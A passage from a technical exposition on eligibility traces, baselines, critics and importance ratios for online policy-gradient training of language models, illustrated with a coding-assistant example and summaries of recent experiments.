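$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t z_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \sum_{s=1}^{t} \beta^{t-s} g_s = \sum_{s=1}^{T} g_s \sum_{t=s}^{T} \beta^{t-s} r_t$$

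In the example, the score of 0.5 from step 1 precedes rewards at steps 3 and 5. Their discounted sum is 0.8² + 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.05, so the forward form changes weight 1 by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.05 ≈ 0.052. The trace made the same total change in two updates, 0.032 at step 3 and 0.020 at step 5.

The forward form is easier to interpret, but a learner can't apply it until the later rewards are known, and in an endless stream some are always missing. Baxter and Bartlett show that leaving out the rewards after step $T$ changes the average by at most a constant divided by $T$.

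The two forms also differ because OLPOMDP changes the policy between scores, whereas a learner that waits can compute every score under one policy and then make a single update. If the assistant chose another shared file at step 4, weight 1 would already be 0.032 and the new score would be 0.492 instead of 0.5. This difference is small, but larger updates or longer traces would leave more of the sum out of date. A step size that changes over time also makes the forms differ, since the online learner uses the step size at the time of the reward, not the action.

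### What the fading leaves out

Making old scores fade introduces a bias, and the identity from the discussion of objectives shows where it comes from. Discounted values, averaged over the states a policy visits, equal the average reward divided by 1−β (with β in place of γ). Multiplying by 1−β and taking the gradient of both sides gives

$$\nabla \bar r = \underbrace{(1-\beta)\sum_s d(s)\,\nabla v^\beta(s)}_{\text{change in discounted values}} + \underbrace{(1-\beta)\sum_s \nabla d(s)\, v^\beta(s)}_{\text{change in time spent in each state}}$$

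GPOMDP's estimate converges to the change in discounted values and omits the change in the fraction of time spent in each state. The omitted part vanishes as β approaches 1, even though the values $v^\beta(s)$ grow without limit. The growing amount, $\bar r/(1-\beta)$, is the same in every state, and it cancels because the fractions of time always add up to 1. The remaining differences in value between states stay bounded, so multiplying them by the factor 1−β makes them approach zero.

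How close β has to be to 1 depends on the mixing time, which measures how long a process's starting state keeps affecting where it is likely to be. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by starting the same process from two different states and comparing the probabilities of where each copy will be after $t$ steps. The distance between the two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The mixing time τ is the first $t$ at which this distance is at most 1/e, about 0.37, for every pair of starting states.

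For example, suppose a project's build either works or is broken and has a 1% chance of switching at each step. Two copies that start in different states are a distance of 0.98ᵗ apart after $t$ steps, so the mixing time is 50. If each step with a working build earns a reward of 1, an action that makes the build slightly more likely to work has an effect that fades by a factor of 0.98 per step. The trace adds its own fading, so it captures a share (1 − 0.98)/(1 − 0.98β) of the true gradient:

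| β | Memory of the trace, 1/(1−β) | Share of the gradient captured | Variance of the trace, relative to one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 2% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 9% | 2.8 |
| 0.98 | 50 steps | 51% | 25 |
| 0.998 | 500 steps | 91% | 250 |

The estimate is usually considered good when the trace's memory, 1/(1−β), exceeds the mixing time τ. In this example, a memory slightly longer than τ recovers only about half of the gradient. A memory ten times as long recovers 91%, but the trace is much noisier. Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver state that, in general, the bias is proportional to τ(1−β), while the variance of the gradient estimate grows as 1/(1−β)².

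A gradient estimate that is too small does little harm if its direction is roughly right. Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver note that a small update will improve the average reward if the estimate is within 90° of the true gradient. But the direction can also be wrong. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 four steps later, a trace with β = 0.8 favours the smaller reward, just as a low γ did.

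Greensmith and colleagues show that β = 0, which leaves the trace no memory of earlier actions, gives an exact gradient when each action affects only its own reward and not later situations. An assistant that answers unrelated trivia questions comes close to this case, but one that builds on its own code does not, because the code it writes now affects the situations it faces later.

Baxter and colleagues tested the trade-off on a problem with three states and two actions, small enough to calculate the true gradient. The problem mixed so quickly that even β = 0 gave a gradient estimate with no measurable error in direction and an overall error of 7.7%. A version that gathered accurate estimates before each update reached a near-optimal policy in about 100 steps, while OLPOMDP, which updates at every step, took about 1,000 with its best step size. On a harder task, using a small network to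 steer a simulated puck to a target, the online version was considerably slower and didn't reliably find a good policy.

For a deployed language model, nobody knows the mixing time. Aberdeen and Baxter (2025; originally 2002) point out in *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* that the mixing time is difficult to calculate for an arbitrary problem. If the effects of a coding decision last for 100,000 tokens, β would have to be well above 0.99999 per token. If the assistant deletes the only copy of a database, the effects may never fade, in which case no β below 1 is high enough.

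### Trace decay is not the objective's discount factor

GPOMDP's objective is average reward, and β controls only how the algorithm estimates the gradient. Lowering β from 0.99 to 0.8 makes the estimate less noisy and more biased, but doesn't change how much later rewards count in the objective. It is easy to confuse β with γ because both multiply later rewards by a shrinking weight.

The biased estimate need not be the exact gradient of a more short-sighted objective. The natural candidate for such an objective is the discounted value averaged over the states the policy visits, but by the identity above, that quantity is always proportional to average reward, so its exact gradient points in the same direction for every β. Greensmith and colleagues add that the vector GPOMDP estimates need not be the gradient of any function.

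This can lead to a bad policy. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, study the equivalent problem in episodes, where most policy-gradient algorithms discount the rewards after each action but weight early and late actions equally. In one of their examples, a single parameter controls two successive choices between the same two actions. Action A earns 2 more than action B at the first choice. At the second choice, it earns 4 less immediately but 200 more afterwards. With γ = 0, the update counts only immediate rewards, so the loss of 4 outweighs the gain of 2 and the policy moves towards always choosing B. That policy earns a total of −99, while always choosing A would earn +99. Always choosing B is also the worst policy for the discounted objective, which counts only the first reward when γ = 0.

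The example is contrived, and a higher γ fixes it. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) proves that the error is at most proportional to 1−γ. If γ rises towards 1 fast enough as the step size shrinks, the algorithm converges to a point where the undiscounted objective has zero gradient. This proof also concerns episodes, and it requires the step size to approach zero, which would eventually leave a learner unable to adapt to a changing codebase.

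An eligibility trace can work with either discounted return or average reward as the objective. *Incremental Policy Gradients for Online Reinforcement Learning Control* derives separate updates for each, none of which need an episode end or a learned estimate of future reward.

### Comparing rewards with a baseline

If every reward is 0 or 1, OLPOMDP never directly discourages a choice. An accepted change makes all recent choices more likely, and a rejected one leaves the policy unchanged. Good choices still become more likely than bad ones in the long run because they receive more credit, but learning is very noisy.

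It helps to subtract a baseline $b$ from each reward, which makes the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r_t - b)\,z_t$. If the assistant's changes are accepted 90% of the time and $b = 0.9$, an acceptance counts as +0.1 and a rejection as −0.9. The baseline adds no bias because the expected score is zero, so a constant times the score is also zero on average. The baseline can depend on the situation, as long as it doesn't depend on the action chosen. GRPO uses the group average as the baseline. A deployed assistant can use a running average of past rewards instead.

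In an extreme case, a baseline can cut the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of about 1,800. Suppose the developer accepts 90% of changes at random, whatever the assistant does, so the true gradient is zero and every movement of the weights is noise. Without a baseline, the steady part of the reward multiplies each score at every step as the score fades from the trace, giving it a total weight of 1/(1−β). With β = 0.99 that weight is 100, which raises the variance by a factor of 10,000. Subtracting the average reward leaves only the random part, whose contributions don't accumulate in the same way.

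The same calculation probably explains why Baxter and colleagues give the variance as growing with 1/(1−β)², while Aberdeen and Baxter give 1/(1−β). The squared rate fits rewards with a nonzero average, and the slower rate fits rewards that fluctuate around zero.

The average reward is a convenient baseline but not always the best one. Greensmith and colleagues derive the constant that minimises the variance, under the simplifying assumption of independent samples:

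$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g\rVert^2\, v\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g\rVert^2\right]}$$

Here $v$ is the discounted value after an action, and the best baseline, $b^*$, is subtracted from that value instead of from each reward. The formula gives more weight to moments with large scores. In a language model, a token with a probability near 1 has a score near zero, so $b^*$ mostly reflects the moments when the model was uncertain. Subtracting the average reward is close to optimal only when the size of the score is only weakly related to the value.

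### Adding a critic

A baseline improves the comparison, but the learner still has to wait for the reward. A critic, a learned estimate $v_w(s)$ of future reward with its own weights $w$, can provide feedback earlier. After each step the learner computes the temporal-difference error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\, v_w(s_{t+1}) - v_w(s_t)$$

which is the reward plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on assigning credit to individual turns of language agents, describes temporal-difference learning as estimating how each transition changes the value of the current state.

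Suppose γ = 0.99 and the critic's prediction rises from 5.0 to 5.3 when the assistant finds the cause of a bug. No reward has arrived, but the temporal-difference error is δ = 0 + 0.99 × 5.3 − 5.0 ≈ 0.25, so the assistant gets credit immediately. Later the developer accepts the repair, for a reward of 1, and the prediction drops from 5.9 to 5.0. The error is then only 1 + 0.99 × 5.0 − 5.9 = 0.05, because the prediction of 5.9 already included the expected reward for acceptance.

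The actor-critic version of the trace uses δ in place of the reward. The policy is the actor, and both sets of weights have a trace:

$$z_t = \gamma\lambda\, z_{t-1} + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \delta_t\, z_t$$

$$e_t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1} + \nabla_w v_w(s_t), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\, \delta_t\, e_t$$

The critic's update is TD(λ), a classic method for learning predictions. Its parameter λ, from 0 to 1, sets how much the learner relies on the critic. At λ = 0, each error affects only the latest action, so the critic's prediction has to represent all later consequences. At λ = 1, the predictions in successive errors cancel, leaving the actual discounted return minus $v_w(s_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline for the actor.

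An average-reward objective has no discount factor γ. The learner subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from the TD error δ, and the trace decays by a factor of λ at each step instead of γλ.

In forward form, action $a_t$ receives the advantage

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

Episodic training of language models uses the same sum. *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, applies it to models that fill in text over several steps, and sets the values and advantages after the last step to zero. A continuing task has no last step, so the critic must always predict what comes next. The forward and backward forms also give different results here if the critic changes during the run, because the prediction added in one error no longer exactly matches the one subtracted in the next.

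*TPPO* (2026) shows that in ordinary fine-tuning, where γ = 1 and a single final reward of 0 or 1 marks success, an ideal critic would give the true advantage of each token, which is how much the token changes the probability of eventual success. With such a critic and λ = 1, the difference in credit between two neighbouring tokens equals the earlier token's true advantage. When λ is lower, the difference also depends on the later token's estimated advantage.

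A critic also allows the trace to be much shorter than the objective's horizon. The γ of 0.99979 per token from the earlier table gives an effective horizon of about 4,750 tokens, while with λ = 0.95 the trace lasts only about 20 tokens. This greatly reduces the noise, but the February decision to create a shared settings file can then get appropriate credit only if the critic's prediction changes within about 20 tokens of the decision, because the trace fades long before the March conflict occurs.

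Errors in the critic therefore bias the policy's updates. Greensmith and colleagues construct cases in which even a perfect critic isn't the best choice, because a different function removes all the variance without adding bias. Elsayed and colleagues' streaming algorithms, Stream-X, combine traces of this kind with measures that keep the updates stable.

An eligibility trace can also be used without a critic. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) trains Qwen3 language models with up to 8 billion parameters this way, passing credit only to earlier tokens selected by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was when it wrote them. The paper describes this selection rule as a heuristic. The method improved the models' mathematical reasoning and made their answers markedly shorter. Each attempt at a problem still had an end, so the experiment supports fading credit as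 a training technique for language models but doesn't test learning in a continuing task.

### What the convergence proofs cover

The firmest result is for GPOMDP with fixed weights. Baxter and Bartlett prove that its estimate converges with probability 1 to the biased gradient, which approaches the true gradient as β approaches 1. They assume that the number of states is finite, that rewards and scores are bounded, and that the long-run fraction of time spent in each state doesn't depend on the starting state. Their basic algorithm chooses actions from the current observation or a fixed number of recent ones, which fits a model with a limited context window reasonably well.

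OLPOMDP is harder to analyse because the policy changes while the trace still contains old scores, so an individual update may not point along the gradient, even on average. Bartlett and Baxter nevertheless prove almost-sure convergence in *Stochastic Optimisation of Controlled Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, but only to the vicinity of a local maximum, where no small change to the weights helps but a very different policy may be much better. The companion paper's conditions for the algorithm include step sizes that shrink towards zero, but not too quickly. When Baxter and colleagues tried this on their three-state problem, learning was intolerably slow, so their reported results use fixed step sizes.

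Proofs for the critic version have similar limits. Di Castro and Meir (2010), in *A Convergent Online Single Time Scale Actor Critic Algorithm*, show that an online actor-critic reaches a neighbourhood of a local maximum of average reward. Their critic is linear, meaning it predicts with a weighted sum of fixed features, so the proof doesn't cover a neural network that learns its own features. Nota and Thomas note that temporal-difference learning can diverge with nonlinear critics.

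Traces make proofs harder, because a proof has to follow both the environment's state and the trace, which can take a continuum of values even if the environment has finitely many states. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this for TDC, a method that can learn values from data produced by another policy. Average reward adds further difficulties. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026), earlier results for learning values under average reward all had some weakness that their discounted counterparts lacked, such as an assumption that rules out even a simple table of values. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) modifies the TD(λ) update so that its error bounds no longer require a carefully chosen initial step size.

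Not knowing the mixing time also weakens the theoretical guarantees. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) proves that its algorithm's average error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, apart from a remainder due to the limits of the policy and critic, but setting the algorithm's parameters requires knowing the mixing time $\tau$. Without it, the error can still shrink as $T^{-1/2+\epsilon}$, provided that $T$ exceeds about $\tau^{2/\epsilon}$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a mixing time of only 10 steps, this means $10^{20}$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

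*Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) relaxes the assumptions about the environment. It gives the first guarantees for learning from a finite amount of experience in one unbroken run when the environment is weakly communicating, meaning the agent can always recover from its mistakes. The paper leaves function approximation, including neural networks, to future work.

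No result here covers a large language model that learns with a fixed step size from users whose needs change. Baxter and Bartlett also assume that the set of states a policy keeps returning to, its recurrent class, stays the same as the weights change. An update that teaches the assistant to delete files without asking could violate this assumption by letting the assistant enter a situation that no later policy can leave.

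## Running a trace on a language model

The two-weight example leaves out most of the engineering. A deployed model has billions of weights and serves thousands of people at once, and its weights change before old scores have faded from the trace.

### Fading per token or per turn

Suppose the coding assistant writes a turn of 500 tokens and the developer then accepts the change. A trace that fades by a factor of 0.95 per token remembers about 20 tokens, so nearly all the credit goes to the end of the turn, which may be a polite offer to make further changes. A trace that fades by 0.8 per turn remembers about five turns and credits every token of the latest one equally. After a turn of $L$ tokens with scores $g_1, \ldots, g_L$, the two traces become

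$$z \leftarrow \beta^{L} z + \sum_{i=1}^{L} \beta^{L-i} g_i \;\;\text{(per token)}, \qquad z \leftarrow \beta z + \sum_{i=1}^{L} g_i \;\;\text{(per turn)}$$

A token trace with β = 0.99955 reaches just as far, since its decay over 500 tokens is 0.99955⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.8. But its reach depends on how much the assistant writes. A 2,000-token explanation cuts older credit to 41% of its size, even if the explanation changed nothing in the repository, while a ten-token command leaves 99.6%.

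Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found some support for using turns. They trained search agents with a critic and measured how its predictions varied within an attempt. Across 2,048 attempts from one training run, averaging eight turns each, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variance. The predictions mostly changed when a search result came back, not while the agent was writing its query.

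Equal credit within a turn is still coarse. Ren and colleagues therefore let a turn-level advantage set the average credit of turn $k$ and use a short token-level trace to distribute it:

$$A_{k,i} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \left(A_{k,i}^{\text{token}} - \text{mean}_i\, A_{k,i}^{\text{token}}\right)$$

Subtracting the mean stops the token-level part from changing the turn's total credit. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 40.9% with ordinary token-level credit, 41.8% with turn-level credit alone and 48.1% with both. The 0.9-point gain from turn-level credit alone may have nothing to do with credit, because that version also used a different correction for outdated data, which by itself added 2.4 points in the full method. Each setting had only one training run.

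*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared token-level and turn-level credit on four agent benchmarks. Turn-level credit solved 78% of box-pushing puzzles against 35% for token-level credit, but token-level credit did slightly better on a simulated shopping site. Combining the two did best on all four benchmarks. On the shopping site, adding the raw token advantages to the turn advantages gave a success rate of 55.0%, while subtracting the mean from the token advantages first gave 72.8%. *VAGEN* (2025) also has separate discount factors for turns and tokens, but it gives each turn's advantage to the turn's last token and works backwards through the earlier tokens.

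These methods start their calculations at the end of an attempt. In an endless stream, a server could wait until each turn ends, then add up the log-probabilities of its tokens and compute a single gradient for the trace. This also works for a token trace if the sum gives earlier tokens less weight and no reward arrives during the turn. The server needs a separate gradient for each token only if a critic's errors must update the model while it is still writing.

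### Where to keep the trace

At 32 bits per entry, a trace for 8 billion weights takes 32 GB, twice as much as the weights themselves in a 16-bit format. Storing the trace in 16 bits would halve its size but could stop the entries from fading. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers differ by at least 0.39%. Multiplying an entry by β = 0.999 changes it by only 0.1%, so the result rounds back to the old value.

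The trace is much smaller if the developer trains only an adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights, and keeps the main weights fixed. The trace for an adapter with 40 million weights takes 160 MB. That is manageable for one user, but 10,000 simultaneous conversations with separate traces would need 1.6 TB. A critic also needs a trace for its own weights, although the critic can be smaller than the policy. Chen and colleagues built their critic from the first two of the original model's 28 layers, which cut the critic's computing time by about 90% and gave higher success rates than the full-depth critic.

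Sharing one trace among all users would save memory but misassign credit. Suppose the assistant has just created a settings file for Alice when Bob, who is working on something unrelated, accepts a bug fix. The update is

$$\alpha\, r_{\text{Bob}}\,(z_{\text{Alice}} + z_{\text{Bob}})$$

so Alice's settings file gets credit for Bob's bug fix. The error averages out over many such coincidences, because Bob's reward doesn't depend on what the assistant did for Alice. But the noise is severe. With 10,000 equally active users, the shared trace has to remember 50,000 turns to cover the last five of each user. Only one turn in 10,000 then belongs to the user who gave the reward. If the scores are uncorrelated and similar in size, the irrelevant part of the trace is about 100 times as large as the relevant part.

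Users can share an adapter without sharing a trace. The server multiplies each user's reward by that user's own trace and applies the result to the common weights. To avoid the memory cost as well, it can store the text of each conversation and compute the forward form later. A token and the probability with which the model wrote it take about eight bytes:

| What the server stores | One conversation | 10,000 conversations |
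|---|---|---|
| Trace for all 8 billion weights | 32 GB | 320 TB |
| Trace for a 40-million-weight adapter | 160 MB | 1.6 TB |
| 100,000 tokens with their probabilities | 0.8 MB | 8 GB |

Once enough rewards have arrived, the server runs the stored text through the model again and weights each action by the discounted rewards that followed it. With a fade of 0.8 per turn, it has to wait 20 turns to include 99% of the total weight. If the developer takes ten minutes per turn, the wait is more than three hours, and the assistant may keep repeating a mistake in the meantime. The server could avoid the delay by rebuilding the trace from the last 20 turns whenever a reward arrives, but it would process each turn about 20 times. Both methods store experience, so the learner is still online but no longer streaming.

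### Scores from earlier versions of the model

Stored text also helps with stale scores. Suppose the assistant had a 50% chance of choosing a shared settings file and chose it, giving the weight a score of 0.5. Later updates raise that chance to 90%, so the same choice would now give a score of only 0.1. The trace still contains the old 0.5, reduced only by fading.

The current policy would also make this choice more often than the old one did. An importance ratio corrects for this. It is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the model took it, here 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Multiplying the current score of 0.1 by this ratio gives the correct contribution, 0.18, which is little more than a third of the one in the trace. A server can calculate this from stored text but not from the trace alone, because the trace has already added the old score to all the others.

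*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how stale a language model's training data can be without harming training. Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 maths problems. In conventional training, the model writes a large batch of answers and the trainer makes several updates from them, so the data become staler with each update. Piché and colleagues instead sent the new weights to the model after every update, even if it was halfway through an answer. The beginning of a long answer could therefore come from a much older policy than the end.

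Their trainer used importance ratios, capped at 5 so that a few answers couldn't dominate. To measure how far the data had strayed from the current policy, they calculated the effective sample size of $N$ samples with ratios $w_i$:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i w_i^2}$$

The normalized effective sample size is 1 when all the ratios are equal. Ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give 0.57, so those four samples are worth about 2.3 fresh ones. Some tokens were more than 50,000 samples old, or about 50 updates, yet the effective sample size stayed close to that of conventional training with eight updates per batch. The system learned about twice as fast as conventional training with 32 updates per batch. Conventional training was already somewhat unstable at 32 updates and diverged at 64.

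Changing the weights mid-answer also left the model with cached calculations from older weights. Recomputing the cache brought its output only slightly closer to that of the newest policy, so a deployed assistant could probably keep its cache when its weights change during a conversation.

This is encouraging for traces, since they also give recent choices the most weight. But Piché and colleagues trained only on finished answers and computed every gradient from scratch using the stored text. They used a small learning rate and averaged over 1,024 answers per update. Using a trace to update the model's weights after every turn would mix scores from more varied policies, unless something bounds the size of each update.

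Importance ratios can also be computed per token or per turn. A token's ratio corrects the probability of that token given the preceding text, but not the probability of the current policy writing that text. Multiplying the ratios over a whole turn corrects both. Ren and colleagues show how this choice affects a lower bound on how much an update improves the policy. They consider $K$ turns of at most $L$ tokens, with a total reward between 0 and 1, and let Δ be a limit on how far the update can shift the distribution over whole turns, measured by KL divergence. With turn ratios, the bound is the estimated improvement minus $K(K-1)\Delta$. With token ratios, it is lower by a further $K(L-1)\Delta$.

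For eight turns of 500 tokens and Δ = 0.001, the penalty is 0.056 with turn ratios and about 4 with token ratios. A penalty of 4 is larger than any possible improvement, so the guarantee is useless with token ratios. In practice, turn ratios raised the 4-billion-parameter model's search scores by a modest 1.0 to 3.1 points. Ren and colleagues clip the product of ratios to keep it from becoming extreme.

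### What has left the context window

A language model can base its next choice only on the text in its context window, but a trace can last longer. If the February decision has left the window by the time of the March conflict, the trace can still make the assistant less likely to choose shared settings files in future. However, the assistant can't learn from the trace that its own earlier decision caused the conflict, so it has to find that in the repository or in notes it kept.

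Writing a note is also an action, so a trace can credit it. Aberdeen and Baxter work this out for a policy whose memory can be in one of several states. The policy uses one set of parameters to choose the next memory state and another to choose the action, and each set has its own trace. These policies often failed to learn to use the memory. If actions don't depend on the memory, changing it can't affect the reward, so the gradient for the memory's parameters is zero. A policy with random initial parameters starts close to this situation. Aberdeen and Baxter made learning easier by allowing each memory state to lead to only a few others, so that different histories left different memories.

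A pre-trained language model has an advantage here because it can already read and write notes. But if an assistant never read its notes, nothing would train it to write better ones.

The context window also complicates the forward form. To recompute the score of an old token, the server needs the exact text that was in the model's window at the time, including the contents of files that have since changed. Any other text would change the token's probability and make the importance ratio wrong.

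### Traces in language-model experiments

The language-model experiments with traces have all used separate problems with a final score. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, added a trace to GRPO, computing it after each finished answer. GRPO has no critic to supply temporal-difference errors, so they used the answer's group advantage $A$ as the error at every token. Ignoring clipping, the credit for token $j$ in an answer of $T$ tokens is then

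$$A \sum_{t=j}^{T} \lambda^{t-j} = A\,\frac{1-\lambda^{T-j+1}}{1-\lambda}$$

A trace that carries one final reward gives the most credit to the last tokens, but this method adds the same advantage again at every token, so earlier tokens accumulate more credit. With λ = 0.99, the last token gets a credit of $A$, while every token more than 300 places before the end gets between 95$A$ and 100$A$. Because the method gives most of a long answer almost equal credit and the ending less, it provides little evidence of how well a trace carries a late reward back to its cause.

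Parthasarathi and colleagues trained four models on four sets of maths problems and tested them on five benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 33.4% to 34.6% and from 33.5% to 36.3% for two models with 1.5 billion parameters, from 14.2% to 20.0% for one with 3 billion, and from 42.9% to 45.1% for one with 7 billion. A variant whose trace weighted the earliest tokens as much as the latest sometimes did better, so the gains may not come from the trace fading with distance. Training was less stable than with GRPO. They limited negative advantages to −0.1 to stabilise it, but the models still moved much further from their starting points.

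*Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* tested GRPO-λ without that limit, alongside its own method, S-trace. The figures below are percentage-point changes in average score relative to GRPO. For the two smaller models, the score is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds.

| Qwen3 model | GRPO-λ | S-trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | −0.5 | +1.8 |
| 4 billion | +5.3 | +6.2 |
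| 8 billion | −1.4 | +2.6 |

GRPO-λ therefore helped only one of the three models. S-trace raised the average score of all three, but the 8-billion-parameter model did worse on one of its three benchmarks, the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, scoring 58.6% with S-trace and 69.6% with GRPO.

When a token's probability has already changed too much, clipping removes its gradient, which also removes its share of credit from later tokens. S-trace instead weights that share by the later token's importance ratio, so the earlier token keeps the credit if the later token is within the limits. It passes such credit only to the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain. With a random 20%, the 4-billion-parameter model's average was still about 2.6 points above GRPO's, so choosing uncertain tokens accounts for a little over half of the 6.2-point gain.

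The paper also bounds the expected difference between this estimate and that of an ordinary trace with clipping. Leaving out factors that don't depend on the trace or the policy's movement, the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\sqrt{\kappa}$$

where κ limits the KL divergence between the policy that wrote the answers and the one being updated. Raising γλ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the first factor 11 times as large, so κ has to be 121 times smaller to keep the same bound. A longer trace thus requires a policy that moves less between writing an answer and learning from it. The bound compares two estimates with each other, however, and doesn't show that either is close to the true gradient. In the experiments, traces that credited every token had larger gradients and trained unstably at both λ = 0.9 and λ = 0.99.

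Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, made the discount depend on the model's uncertainty. The weight of token $t$ is

$$w_t = \exp\left(-\alpha \sum_{s=1}^{t} \tilde H_s\right)$$

where $\tilde H_s$ is the entropy at token $s$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the discount. The weight fades forwards from the start of the answer, whereas a trace fades backwards from the reward. In the main version, the discount applies only to answers with below-average rewards, so successful answers keep their full credit.

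Chawla and colleagues trained adapters for two small Qwen 2.5 models on school maths problems. The 3-billion-parameter model finished at 84.6% with or without the discount. The 1.5-billion-parameter model finished at 68.6% with it and 66.0% without it, but each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. They also report that the discount made the larger model's training rewards 3.6 times less variable. That result is doubtful because the paper lists identical variances for GRPO at both model sizes, which separate runs would be very unlikely to produce. For the smaller model, the variance with the discount was almost twice that of GRPO.

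These experiments show that changing how credit is spread over an answer can improve training, at least in mathematics and with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They don't test the difficulties of learning from a continuous stream, because the trainer compared several answers to each problem, no reward for one answer affected another, and the trace restarted with each answer. A test closer to deployment would have to delay rewards until after unrelated turns and check whether the right choice still gets the credit.

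### Why long outputs give noisy gradients

Jang (2026) explains in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, a correction to remarks in an interview, how noise in the gradient estimate grows with the length of an answer. With one final reward, the estimate for an answer of $T$ tokens is the reward times the sum of $T$ scores. Its variance has one term for each token and a covariance term for each of the $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of tokens. The scores are uncorrelated, but multiplying them all by the same reward can make the products correlated. In the worst case, the variance then grows with $T^2$. Treating each token as a separate action reduces the variance only if some rewards arrive before the end, because the estimate can then ignore, for each token, the rewards that came before it.

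Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, link this noise to a common failure in which a model improves for hundreds of updates, its gradient suddenly surges and its performance collapses. They replace GRPO's plain group average with a weighted one, which gives more weight to answers that have accumulated large scores, since those contribute the most noise. Under some simplifying conditions, the best baseline at token $t$ is

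$$B_t^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G_t W_t]}{\mathbb{E}[W_t]}, \qquad W_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \lVert g_j \rVert^2$$

where $G_t$ is the total reward from token $t$ onwards. This extends the constant baseline of Greensmith and colleagues by letting it change from token to token.

Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1 and $W_t = 10$, while a wrong one has a reward of 0 and $W_t = 30$. The plain average reward is 0.5, but the weighted baseline is 10/40 = 0.25. Using the weighted baseline changes the wrong answer's advantage from −0.5 to −0.25 and the correct one's from 0.5 to 0.75. The sum of squared advantages, weighted by $W_t$, falls from 10 to 7.5.

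Computing every $\lVert g_j \rVert^2$ exactly would need a separate gradient for each token. Li and colleagues approximate it, up to a constant factor that cancels in the baseline, from the probabilities the model has already calculated:

$$\lVert g_j \rVert^2 \propto 1 - 2\pi(y_j) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$$

Here $y_j$ is the token the model wrote and $v$ runs over its vocabulary. If the model has only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the result is 0.0002 for the likely token and 1.96 for the unlikely one.

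With this baseline, an 8-billion-parameter model reached a peak score of 30.3% on the AIME 2025 competition, compared with 25.3% for GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model that could run Python code reached 28.1%, compared with 18.5%. Groups of four answers worked about as well as groups of 32 and used about two thirds fewer training tokens.

A stream can't supply even a group of four, but the same reasoning suggests a baseline for the trace. The update is proportional to $(r_t - b)\,z_t$, and the constant that minimises its mean squared size is

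$$b = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[r_t \lVert z_t \rVert^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z_t \rVert^2\right]}$$

A learner could estimate both averages as it runs. But this calculation ignores the correlation between successive updates, which share most of their trace. Using a single constant for easy and hard requests would also credit the assistant for routine successes and blame it for failures that no policy could have avoided.

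## Why updates from single experiences become unstable, and what steadies them

In the language-model experiments above, each update averaged over many answers (1,024 in Piché and colleagues' experiments). An assistant that updates after every turn has only one sample per update, so the problems that a large batch keeps small are not reduced.

An occasional huge gradient can destabilize updates from single experiences. If one answer in a batch of 1,024 has a gradient 100 times the usual size, it adds only about a tenth of a usual gradient to the average. In an update by itself, it moves the weights 100 times as far as normal. A change in reward scale can also make updates too large. If one developer rates changes from 0 to 1 and the next rates them from 0 to 10, a step size that suits the first is ten times too large for the second.

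Successive experiences also resemble one another. If an assistant spends a week working in Rust, that week's updates suit Rust, and nothing in the data keeps it from getting worse at Python. Many algorithms address this with experience replay, in which they store past transitions (a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation) and train on random samples of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that this breaks up short-term correlations and mixes old experience with new.

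### The stream barrier

Elsayed and colleagues tested what happens without these aids. They took three standard algorithms, PPO, SAC and DQN (which learns to predict the value of each action), cut their storage to one transition and made them update at every step. They also tested two classical algorithms designed for streams, Q-learning and an incremental actor-critic, replacing the simpler functions these originally used with neural networks. The tests covered 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks. They tried 30 configurations of each algorithm and picked the best one for each task.

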